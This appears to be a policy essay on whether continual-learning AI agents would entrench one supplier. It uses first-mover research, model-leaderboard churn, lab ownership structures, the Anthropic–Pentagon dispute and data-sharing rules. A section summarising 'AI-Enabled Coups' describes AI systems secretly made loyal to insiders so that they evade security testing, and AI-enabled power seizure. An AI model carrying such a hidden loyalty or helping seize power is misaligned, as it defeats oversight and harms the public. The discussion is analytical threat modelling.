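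Lieberman and Montgomery (1998), in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages*, doubt that Golder and Tellis defined market categories correctly. Golder and Tellis count 3M's Thermofax as the pioneer in copying machines and Xerox as a follower. But Thermofax needed coated paper and the Xerox machine didn't, so Xerox could equally be counted as a successful pioneer in plain-paper copying. Golder and Tellis reply that if categories are narrow enough, every leader becomes a pioneer and nothing could disprove the theory of first-mover advantage. AI markets are also hard to define, because a chatbot, a coding assistant and an agent that works alone for a day could be one market or three.

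Whether a study finds an advantage for pioneers also depends on its methods. Lieberman and Montgomery describe an analysis by Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon of 90 statistical tests from 22 studies. VanderWerf and Mahon examined four choices that might favor pioneers: measuring success by market share, selecting particular industries, ignoring each firm's initial capabilities, and leaving out failures. A study that made none of these choices had an 8 percent chance of finding an advantage for pioneers, and one that made all four had a 99 percent chance. Leaving out failures had no clear effect by itself, which is hard to reconcile with Golder and Tellis's results.

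Even a real difference in market share might not come from being early. When Robinson and Fornell accounted for product quality, price, advertising and the number of competitors, pioneering no longer had a clear effect on share. Pioneers may have been better firms to begin with, or their head start may have let them make better products, in which case adjusting for quality removes part of the advantage the researchers wanted to measure. The same problem would arise with AI suppliers, because the flywheel is supposed to work by making agents better.

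Profit may not track market share. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, William Boulding and Markus Christen found in 2003 that, on average across industries, being first reduced long-term profits. Lieberman told the magazine that "on balance, first-movers don't do well," though he added that many disappear before anyone can study them.

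Pioneers that survive can keep their advantage for a long time. Huff and Robinson (1994), in *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry*, studied surviving brands in 34 categories of frequently bought consumer goods. The second firm to enter needed more than two decades to eliminate the pioneer's advantage in market share. The later the second firm entered, the larger the pioneer's advantage was.

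### What fast-changing technology does to leaders

AI models change every few months, much faster than household goods such as soap. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) lists changes in technology among the main disadvantages of moving first, because they give newcomers a way into the market. The others are that established firms may be slow to adapt, that followers can use what the pioneer paid for, and that followers can wait until they know which technology works and what customers want.

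In the encyclopedia entry, Lieberman applies this to learning curves. A firm can protect a technological lead by moving quickly down its learning curve, but he thinks the lead is hard to keep when technology advances rapidly, because rivals have more chances to leap ahead. This bears on the fifth premise of the argument about AI agents, which is that experience keeps its value when the technology changes.

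Suarez and Lanzolla (2007), in *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory*, argue that how long an early leader stays ahead depends on how fast the technology and the market change. A Zawya article (2005) makes the same argument with examples. Hoover began selling upright vacuum cleaners in 1908, but by 1930 fewer than 5 percent of households had one. The technology also changed slowly, so Hoover had time to win each new group of customers. Sony's Walkman reached a mass market much faster, but its basic design stayed the same for a decade, and after ten years Sony still had about 48 percent of sales. According to the article, early firms are likely to be very vulnerable when both the technology and the market change quickly, as they did for the web browser company Netscape. Both have changed quickly in AI since at least 2022.

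The article treats Sony in personal stereos and Gillette in safety razors as first movers. Golder and Tellis found, however, that Panasonic sold personal stereos nine years before Sony, and that the Star razor came 27 years before Gillette's. These examples still suggest that leaders last longer in calm conditions, but the leaders in them are firms that built large markets rather than the first firms to enter.

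Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas (2016), in *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages*, studied first-mover advantages among 65 mobile phone companies in 19 European markets between 1998 and 2008, when the industry moved from second-generation to third-generation networks. They found that this change reduced the market share and profits that first movers were able to keep. Rapid market growth also reduced their share, because followers could sign up new customers without taking any from the pioneer. The study covers one industry and one change of technology, so other events in those years could have contributed to the results.

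*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, a study of 36 product categories, supports the same conclusion. Pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants gained most from newer technology. They did better where customers wanted variety and worse where customers cared most about quality. This last pattern is a bad sign for early AI suppliers, because a company choosing an agent to do its accounts probably cares much more about accuracy than variety.

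### How long leaders last by luck alone

A leader that stays ahead for 20 years may seem to have something protecting it, but luck alone can produce long leads. Suppose the top two firms in a market are equally good, and their shares drift up and down at random. The chance that the follower overtakes the leader within T years is roughly

2 × Φ(−G / (s√T))

where G is the leader's margin in percentage points, s is the typical yearly change in that margin, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the leader has 40 percent of sales, the follower has 30 percent, and the margin typically changes by 3 points a year, the follower has about a 14 percent chance of overtaking within five years and a 39 percent chance within 15. The leader would probably stay ahead for all 15 years without being any better than its rival.

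*Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate* (Sutton, 2004) compared the history of 45 Japanese manufacturing industries from the mid-1970s to 1999 with a more careful version of this benchmark, in which the typical change in a firm's share grows with the square root of the share. Japan suited this test because mergers, which can suddenly change which firm leads, were very rare there.

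Over one 15-year stretch, the second-largest firm overtook the leader in 11 of the 45 industries. By chance alone, this would be expected in 14.7 industries, with a 95 percent range from 9.4 to 18.9, so leaders lasted a little longer than expected, but not by enough to rule out chance. In 18 industries, the top two firms had drawn level at some point. If they had been evenly matched from then on, about nine pairs should have drawn level again during the second half of the remaining years. Only five did, which suggests that a firm that pulled ahead tended to stay ahead.

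Sutton (2007) concludes that in at least some industries, leaders stay ahead longer than luck would predict. If most industries had a strong flywheel, in which use improves the product and a better product attracts more users, the effect should have been much larger. But the sample includes sugar, pencils and gas meters, where learning from use probably matters very little.

Sutton also warns against looking for one rule that covers every industry. As cash registers went from electromechanical to electronic machines and then to networks of linked computers, one firm after another gained a technical advantage, and market shares swung wildly. Color film technology also changed quickly, but the leading firm gained share for about a decade and then held it for 15 years. In pocket calculators, the top two firms invested more and more in innovation, and both grew at the expense of everyone else.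 Rapid technical change gives rivals a chance to catch up, but a leader that makes the changes itself can stay ahead.

### Memory chips and web search

Intel lost the memory chip market despite its early lead and experience in an industry with a steep learning curve. In 1970 it began selling the first commercially successful DRAM chip, the standard type of memory chip, and for a few years it sold most of these chips. It left the business in 1985.

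Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of chips usually helped little with the next. A leader therefore had to regain its lead every few years, against rivals that had learned from its work and sometimes had newer factories. Computer makers bought chips to a common standard, so they could switch to a cheaper supplier. Intel also left the memory business because Japanese firms invested heavily in it and because Intel had a more profitable business in microprocessors.

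Google is the best-known example of a leader with user data that stayed ahead. It entered the market after other search engines, as UCLA Anderson Review notes, and overtook rivals that had more users. Its early advantage was ranking pages by the links between them, which didn't depend on having many users of its own. It has now led web search for more than 20 years, through changes in its algorithms and the move from desktop computers to phones.

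Google's lead lasted partly because its experience kept its value. When Google replaces the software that ranks its results, it can train and test the new software on its existing records of what people clicked after each search. Rivals also can't see most of those clicks. But Allcott and colleagues estimated that Bing would gain little from them, so the data probably can't explain all of Google's lead.

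Habit and distribution explain much of the rest of Google's lead. A US judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, partly by paying to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones. Search is also free, so a rival can't charge less than Google to attract users and learn from them, as the entrant does in Hagiu and Wright's model, unless it pays people to search.

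| | Memory chips | Web search | AI agents that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does experience survive a change of technology? | Usually only a little | Mostly | It depends on how well old records can train new models |
| Can rivals learn from the leader's work? | Yes, about 30% as much as from their own | Very little | Partly, from the agents' outputs and from staff who move |
| How do customers choose? | On price and quality | Largely by habit and default | Companies compare, but consumers often don't |
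| Can a rival charge less? | Yes | Only by paying users | Yes, where customers pay for each task |

The market for AI models currently resembles the one for memory chips more than the one for web search. Each new generation of models erases much of the advantage gained from the last, and most developers can easily switch to a different model. Agents that learn on the job would make the market somewhat more like search, because a supplier with good records of past jobs could use them to train and test its next model. This effect would be smaller if the new model could already do much of what earlier agents had learned.

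Consumers' personal assistants would be most like search. Many people would use one for free or for a flat monthly fee and keep whichever came with their phone, so an early lead is most likely to last there. Companies that buy agents for accounting or programming have more reason to compare them, so those markets should be more like memory chips at first. But once an agent had learned about a company, switching to another supplier would mean losing what it had learned, which neither chip buyers nor search users had to consider.

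### Changes at the top since GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In the first draft of their paper that September, Korinek and Vipra described a market in which GPT-4 had a large technological lead and OpenAI took most of the sales. A year later, 14 companies had made models that scored higher than the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking based on people's preferences.

The 14 companies had reached the level OpenAI was at 18 months earlier, but OpenAI had kept improving GPT-4 over the same period. It also made the model more than three times as fast and cut the cost of its output by 92 percent. Anthropic briefly took first place on the ranking in March 2024. Google took it that August, and OpenAI regained it within a week. By September, the best followers were almost level with OpenAI. People comparing answers from OpenAI's and Google's best models preferred OpenAI's only about 52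 percent of the time.

Leads have been even shorter in late 2026. On October 28, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then open only to selected users, took first place on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, behind both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, shows a similar pattern. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released on November 9, had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By November 17, Epoch AI had found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead equaled about four months of progress. OpenAI closed that gap in about a week, presumably with a model it had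 been working on for much longer.

The rankings reshuffle every few weeks, but among the same few companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the top three in November 2026, were all in the top five of Korinek and Vipra's September 2024 ranking, along with xAI and Meta. This pattern looks much more like an oligopoly than like a market where any company can take the lead or one where a single firm is certain to keep it.

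### Customers leave more slowly than capability leads fade

OpenAI kept its customers longer than it kept its technological lead. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's products, including ChatGPT, accounted for 39 percent of spending on generative AI. Microsoft's products, which ran on OpenAI's models, accounted for another 30 percent, and Google had 7 percent. By September 2024, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, but OpenAI was still well ahead in users and revenue.

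Korinek and Vipra attribute this to its early start, and argue that users' inertia makes a dominant position more stable. Someone who pays a flat monthly fee for one chatbot has little reason to pay for a second to compare them. INET's *Neural Network Effects* (2024), a summary of the research, adds that people also have to learn how to use a new system. Neither obstacle depends on the model learning anything about its users.

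The 2023 figures need careful reading because the market was tiny. Businesses and consumers spent an estimated $3 billion on generative AI that year, so a 69 percent share was worth about $2 billion. A company could keep all of those customers and still end up with a small part of a market that grew 50-fold.

Microsoft's GitHub Copilot lost more than half of its market share in 2025, even though its revenue roughly doubled. Its figures imply that the whole market grew from less than $1 billion a year to around $4 billion or more. Copilot could fall behind without losing many customers because most of the new spending went to its rivals. Gomez and colleagues found that market growth had the same effect among Europe's phone companies.

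Coding tools may also lose their lead faster than chatbots because programmers try new tools often and can quickly tell whether the code works. A person who asks a chatbot for travel ideas may never find out that another chatbot would have given better advice.

A supplier's share of customers matters more to the argument about learning agents than its model's ranking, because the supplier gains experience from the work its agents do. A firm that kept most of its customers for two years after losing its technical lead could still gather the most experience during those years. If continual learning had arrived in early 2024, OpenAI would have had far more users to learn from than rivals whose models were about as good. In coding, Microsoft would have had that advantage at the start of 2025 and lost most of it within a year.

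### Whether this record applies to agents that learn

GPT-4 lost its lead at a time when models learned very little from use. Korinek and Vipra note that user data was "not the main source of quality gains." OpenAI had by far the most users in 2023, but they did little to improve GPT-4, so the AI record barely tests whether learning from users would keep a leader ahead.

The objection applies less to the reasons rivals could catch up. Investors gave xAI and Anthropic enough money to build leading models, researchers moved between labs, and several companies could buy the chips they needed. None of this depended on whether models learned from use. A leader with learning agents would face the same well-funded rivals. To stay ahead, it would have to gain more from its agents' experience than those rivals gained from research.

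The Epoch index gives a rough idea of how much a leader's experience must be worth to keep it ahead. If a rival's next release puts it four months of progress ahead, as Fable 5.2 was in November, the leader's experience must be worth more than four months of progress. Cursor's small gains from live training suggest that experience is still worth much less than a new generation of models, although such gains could add up over a year.

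Programmers could easily leave Copilot in 2025 because it had learned almost nothing about them that they would miss. A supplier of learning agents would therefore probably lose existing customers more slowly than past changes in market share suggest. Those changes are a better guide to how companies buying their first agent would choose.

Fierce competition can also come before a monopoly. Korinek and Vipra note that many digital platforms began with a first mover, rapid entry and years of heavy losses, until most of the competitors gave up. The AI industry has already lost a few independent developers this way. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection as part of a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of training leading models was a major reason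 for these exits. If costs keep rising faster than revenue, the number of suppliers could shrink even if agents never learn on the job.

Better evidence would come from markets where suppliers already train on live use. If that training strongly reinforces a lead by improving the product and attracting more users, a coding company that does it should stay ahead when a competitor releases a better general model, and its lead should be larger on unusual problems than on common ones. Cursor trains on its users' work, but it also changes its product's underlying model, so its history doesn't yet test this.

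## From a dominant AI supplier to concentrated power

People who worry about a dominant AI supplier may be thinking of its share of sales, its power over prices, its control of other industries or its influence over politics. A firm can have one of these without the others, so a supplier that took nearly all sales of learning agents would not automatically control the economy or the government.

| Position | What the supplier can do | What it would take to reach the next position |
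|---|---|---|
| Large share of AI sales | Sell to most customers today | Customers can't easily leave, and rivals can't take on much more work |
| Pricing power | Charge well above cost for years | Other businesses can't work without the supplier, or it can do their work itself |
| Control over other industries | Decide who can compete in them, and on what terms | Officials depend on the supplier or can't restrain it |
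| Political power | Obtain or block decisions by public institutions | |

William Landes and Richard Posner worked out in 1981 how market share relates to pricing power when one large firm sets the price and small rivals sell as much as they profitably can at that price. The large firm's margin is

(price − cost) / price = s / (ε + (1 − s) × η)

Here cost is the cost of one more task, and s is the firm's share of sales. When the price rises by 1 percent, customers cut their total use by ε percent and rivals expand their sales by η percent.

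Suppose ε is 1.5. If rivals expand easily, with η at 10, a supplier with 80 percent of sales can charge about 30 percent above cost. If rivals can barely expand, with η at 0.5, the same supplier can charge double its cost. A supplier with only 40 percent of sales can then charge 29 percent above cost. Agents that learn about their customers would lower η, because a rival with plenty of spare chips would still have to teach its agent each customer's business.

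Pricing power doesn't guarantee political power either. A US judge ruled against Google in 2024 despite its long dominance of web search. Conversely, a small supplier could have great political influence if an army couldn't operate without it.

### Profits and political influence

A supplier whose customers can't easily leave can earn high margins and spend the profits on lobbying and computing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which companies use economic power to shape policy and public opinion, and the resulting policies increase that power.

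So far, there is little sign of such margins. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. Revenue grew by 45 percent in three months, but Mowshowitz found this disappointing. He thinks customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and that its data storage rules caused problems. Customers therefore seem able to leave. The low margin is weaker evidence, because a company with pricing power may spend the extra revenue on research.

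Much of the money also goes to other companies. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, mostly for computing power, with about $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. At the third quarter's pace, its annual revenue would be about $67 billion. Chipmakers and cloud companies might therefore collect much of the profit from a dominant AI supplier. Some also own shares in it. Broadcom, for example, supplies Anthropic with equipment, offers to finance it, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November.

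Investors seem to expect much larger profits later. Anthropic's share price valued it at about $1.5 trillion when it went public that month (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). But we can't tell from that price whether investors expect customers to be trapped or the market to become enormous.

### Competing with customers

A supplier could also use what it learned from its customers to compete with them. After handling invoices for thousands of companies, it could open its own accounting firm and charge less than the accountants who had corrected its agents' mistakes.

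Software already has a mild version of this conflict. Cursor offers its users Anthropic's models and competes with Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic didn't need Cursor's private records to become a competitor. Cursor responded by building its own model from an open-weight one. A customer without Cursor's engineers, or without a good open model to start from, would have more trouble defending itself.

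An accounting firm also needs licenses, clients' trust and someone to take responsibility for errors. Established companies already have these. This supports Pathways AI's prediction that such companies will gain more from learning agents than AI labs will.

The essay bases part of this prediction on the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that a firm's size depends on whether coordinating work inside the firm costs less than buying it in the market. Information technology has lowered both costs, but according to Pathways AI, it has lowered the cost of internal coordination more, so firms have grown. Agents that share what they learn across departments could continue this trend. A large company might then buy a smaller one mainly for what its agents had learned.

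This would concentrate power within industries, without giving any single firm influence over every industry. An insurer's customers and employees, for example, would have fewer competing insurers to switch to.

There is little evidence for this outcome. Pathways AI notes that many large companies still use old models because their approval processes are slow. Companies that adopt learning agents late would also start gaining experience late, giving faster newcomers an opportunity. The essay also suggests that companies might sell access to what their agents have learned. That could help smaller firms catch up, but only if larger ones were willing to sell.

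### Governments that depend on one supplier

Suppose a tax authority's AI agents have spent five years learning its procedures, and the officials who used to do the work have left. If the supplier refuses a request or raises its price, the authority can't easily replace it. An army would be in a worse position, because it might not discover the supplier's limits until a war.

But governments can pass laws, cancel contracts and take over companies. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how far a state may go when it doesn't trust a supplier.

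The US military began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

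When negotiations failed, the government labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record for these actions "slim." According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers later took the narrower position that military contractors could still use Claude for other work.

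The government's reasons included Anthropic's influence over its own models. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) reported that the government distrusted the company and worried that it had built undisclosed restrictions into its models. The models' unpredictability also came up at the appeals court hearing in May, where Judge Gregory Katsas said, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

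The Pentagon had relied on two laws. Lin ruled against it under one in August, and a month later the appeals court ruled for it under the other, by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree. Since 2018, the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases.

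The two sides disagree about who should set limits on military AI. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that supplying an essential system while keeping control over its lawful uses creates uncertainty for the military. But if suppliers can never refuse, a government could use AI for anything existing law doesn't forbid, and legislators may not have considered what AI makes possible when they wrote it.

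Continual learning would make the Pentagon's concern more serious. A supplier that updates its model every day could change the model's behavior with each update, and officials who tested last week's version would know less about how this week's behaves.

The Pentagon cut off Anthropic, one of the leading developers, and eight months later Anthropic went public at a value of $1.5 trillion. Both sides could withstand the break because the Pentagon could buy other models and Anthropic had other customers, so the dispute does not show that suppliers can already overpower states. If only one capable system were available, the government would find it much harder to drop the supplier and would have a stronger reason to take control of it. A supplier that became too important to lose might therefore end up under state control, which would put economic and military power in the same hands.

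### Who controls the supplier

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, examines the most direct route to political power. People who seize power normally need the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace people with AI systems that obey only that leader. The leaders of an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty that security tests don't detect, then exploit it once an army had deployed them. A few insiders could also keep the best tools for planning, persuasion and cyberattacks to themselves.

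A secret loyalty would be especially dangerous in a single shared model, since every customer's agents would have it. Continual learning could make the loyalty harder to find, because inspectors would have to test each update, but it could also gradually erase the loyalty through catastrophic forgetting.

The main objection is that many people would have to miss such a plot or keep quiet about it. Engineers could expose it, and governments could test the model with other developers' systems. These safeguards weaken as AI agents take over more of the work inside labs, and they would be weakest if no other developer had a system good enough to do the testing.

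OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 shows how much employees can matter. The board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, but he returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Employees helped restore a powerful executive here, but they could also resist one. A lab that needed far fewer people would lose this check on both its board and its executives.

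A few people can have formal control of a leading AI lab. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven co-founders own a company that holds a single Anthropic share with 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters. This lets the founders choose three of the seven directors. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects the other four, although one of its choices needs additional approval. The trust had four trustees at the time, so 11 people effectively chose the board.

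Anthropic's founders can give away 98 percent of their stock and still keep their say over that vote, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If most of the founders can't agree, their share of the vote follows that of the public shareholders. They lose that share once fewer than three founders have been at the company for 90 days.

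This structure protects Anthropic from some kinds of outside control. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the stock and Google 13.4 percent, but neither has a general vote, so they can't use their shares to make the company put profit ahead of safety. They also have contracts with Anthropic, and Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts give them rights over financing and unpaid rent. He found no evidence that any supplier had used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

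The trust offers less protection from the founders. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, but the founders helped select the first ones, and trustees now appoint their successors. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

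Formal votes also don't determine who makes urgent decisions. Frazier said he had seen no explicit rule that Anthropic's board must decide whether to release a dangerous model. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designated substitute makes that decision, but a safety committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can halt a release. Both arrangements would work poorly for learning agents. If a model changed every few hours, the important decisions would include which customers it learned from and which behavior earned a high score, and engineers might make them long before a director heard about them.

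### Losing influence without a dominant supplier

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose most of their influence even if nobody tries to seize power. Workers receive about 60 percent of US national income, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Companies and governments therefore need people to work, buy things and pay taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need, along with voting and consumer choice, has helped keep institutions responsive to people.

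If AI did nearly all the work, a government could raise most of its revenue by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to listen to its citizens. People might still be rich, through investments or government payments, while having little say in what the economy produced. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and some people could no longer afford necessities.

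Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a rough comparison. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that they tended to be less democratic. A decade later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and did not find that oil made them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil and has stayed one. Strong institutions may therefore survive a change in who pays for them, although oil states still need people to staff their government offices and armies.

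*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind, which assume that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. But unemployed voters could demand limits on automation while they still had power, and a financial crisis or a war could stop the necessary investment. Kulveit and colleagues address part of this objection by arguing that people would struggle to coordinate, because companies that benefit from automation would be influencing politics and culture at the same time.

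Their argument depends on AI replacing most human work, but not on one supplier winning. Competition is one of the main causes of that replacement, because a company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose business to one that doesn't.

### Whether three or four suppliers would be safer than one

Having several suppliers would help most with dependence. A government that used three systems could compare their answers, keep working if one failed, and reject a supplier's unreasonable demand. This would help less if each agency relied on a different system that had learned the agency's work, because no agency could switch quickly.

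Customers would benefit less from having several suppliers than one might expect. If customers could not easily switch suppliers, four firms could all charge high prices without discussing them, and each could enter its own customers' industries.

The effect on hidden loyalties depends on how many systems a plot would need. Suppose each supplier's system has a 10 percent chance of being secretly loyal to someone, independently of the others. With four suppliers, the chance that all four are compromised is 0.1⁴, or 0.01 percent. The chance that at least one is compromised is

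1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34 percent

So four suppliers are much safer than one if the honest systems can stop a disloyal one, but more dangerous if one disloyal system can do the damage alone. For example, if an army gave a disloyal system control of all its drones, three honest systems in other ministries would offer little protection.

The suppliers would also not be fully independent. The three leading developers are all American, so the same government can pressure all three. Google owns part of Anthropic, one of its competitors. Microsoft, whose products have run on OpenAI's models, bought Anthropic stock in November. The labs hire each other's researchers too, so they may repeat each other's mistakes.

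Having several suppliers both helps and hinders attempts to limit what governments do with AI. If one supplier refuses to help with mass surveillance, officials can turn to another. A sole supplier's refusal would be harder to get around, but the public would then depend on whoever controlled that supplier to refuse the right things.

Competition also makes it harder for a lab to be cautious. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company won't slow the development of the most advanced models unless the rest of the industry does too, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research. A monopolist could slow down without losing customers, though it might not want to. Three or four firms could agree on a slower pace more easily than 30 could, but they could also fix prices more easily.

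## Rules that could keep the market open

Governments could keep the market for learning agents open by weakening the conditions the deployment flywheel depends on. They have little control over how quickly the gains from experience shrink or how soon experience goes out of date, because both depend mostly on the technology. They have more control over what ties customers to a supplier, what rivals can learn and which suppliers customers can choose.

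| Rule | Premise it would weaken | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can take an agent's memory with them | Experience ties customers to their supplier | A new agent starts with part of what the old one knew |
| The leader has to share usage records | Rivals can't obtain the knowledge another way | Followers learn from work they didn't do |
| Suppliers need permission to train on customers' work | Lessons from one customer help others | The leader pools less of what its agents see |
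| Limits on mergers and exclusive deals | Better agents win enough extra work to widen the gap | Rivals stay independent and can still reach customers |
| More freedom to distill, and open-weight models | Rivals can't obtain the knowledge another way | Rivals copy skills directly |
| Public computing capacity | Better agents win enough extra work to widen the gap | Followers can train models and serve more customers |

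### Taking an agent's memory to another supplier

The EU's Data Act is the closest precedent for a right to move an agent's memory. Its rules on switching cloud services have applied since September 2025. A provider can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and then normally has 30 days to complete the move. From January 12, 2027, providers may not charge for switching. The rules cover software sold as an online service, so they probably cover most AI agents.

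Customers can export the data they put in and the data their use of the service generated, but the supplier can hold back its trade secrets. The notes that the furniture maker's agent wrote about the finance director would probably count as the customer's data, and another agent could read them the same day. The supplier could claim that trained weights are a trade secret. The act also relaxes several duties for services built mainly to one customer's order, and a supplier might argue that a heavily trained agent qualifies.

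Even a clear right to the weights would achieve little, because an adapter works only with the model it was trained for, and a full private copy contains the supplier's main asset, its own model. A right to the records behind the weights would be more useful, including records of each job, what the agent did, how employees corrected it and how the job turned out. The law could also let a customer question its old agent during a handover and train the new one on the answers.

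A rule that makes it easier for customers to move their records to another supplier could raise the price of a first contract, because suppliers would have less reason to offer introductory discounts. Moving the records also gives a second company access to everything confidential in them.

People may not use the right much, either. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest digital platforms to let users move their data. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) counts more than 40 companies, mostly small and medium-sized, that have built on this requirement. That is not many for platforms with hundreds of millions of users. But a company that depends on an expensive agent has more reason to move its records than most people have to move their search history.

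### Sharing the leader's records with rivals

Sharing usage records would act like a larger spillover, so it would limit the cost advantage the leader could build over a newcomer.

In 2024, US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally kept its search monopoly. He later ordered it to share data with "qualified competitors" in search or AI. They can get limited information about Google's index of web pages and about users' searches, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*. Google doesn't have to share its algorithms, ranking signals or trained models.

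The order has taken a long time to put into practice. In May 2026 Mehta refused to suspend the sharing during the appeal, partly because the sharing was still months away. He also told the Justice Department to give 45 days' notice before any rival gets access (MLex, 2026). MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* quotes him as writing that the license terms, the privacy safeguards and the list of qualified rivals were "far from established." In October Google was still telling the court that officials wanted more than the order required, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

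Both sides have appealed. Google disputes the monopoly ruling itself, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). It also objects that it could never take back data it had given to a competitor (MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*). Google and the Justice Department jointly asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as December 9, 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

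The EU's search-data rule, part of the Digital Markets Act, is more detailed. Google has had to comply since March 2024, but its first offer of data to rivals removed 90 to 100 percent of unique queries and excluded AI chatbots. Hardly any rivals took it up, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries* explains that losing almost every rare search made the data close to useless. This fits the Cliqz experiment, where rare queries were the ones that needed more data.

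In July 2026 the Commission specified the data Google must share with rivals from January 2027: what people searched for, which results they saw, how those results ranked and what people clicked. Chatbots with a search function are also eligible to receive it. Rivals pay a price based on Google's cost of sharing and can use the data only to improve search, so they can't train general-purpose AI models on it. Each rival gets access for at most five years and receives the data at least a week after the search. These limits give rivals a reason to develop their own technology.

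To protect users, Google removes account names, exact times and queries that contain rare terms such as street addresses. It also has to place each user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. Rivals have to pass an audit before they receive any data and again every year.

Google appealed in September, saying that the anonymization is inadequate. In *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, Schwartz (2026) reports that a Google executive also said searches would be easier to hack once they left the company's data centers. Google has a commercial interest in that argument, but the privacy risk would be much worse for AI agents. A search is usually a few words long, whereas the record of one job might contain a company's accounts. A rival would also learn most from unusual jobs, which are the easiest to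 trace to a particular customer.

Suppliers could share lessons instead of records. Pilots have done this since 1976 by reporting dangerous incidents confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details before publishing the reports. An AI supplier could likewise describe a problem its agents met and how they solved it, without naming the customer. But it would have a strong incentive to leave out the most valuable cases, and regulators would struggle to notice.

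### When expected sharing weakens competition

Hagiu and Wright warn that data sharing can backfire if firms expect it. They argue that an entrant competes hard for customers partly to get their data, so it has less reason to compete if it expects to receive the leader's data anyway.

Their basic model can illustrate the effect. The incumbent's product was worth 14, and the entrant's started at 11 and rose to 16 with use. Suppose a new law will give the entrant the incumbent's records after one period, and the records will raise the value of the entrant's product straight to 16. The patient entrant, which would otherwise have sold below cost from the start, now waits for the records. The incumbent can then charge 3 above cost in the first period, so customers are worse off by 3, even though firms and customers together gain.

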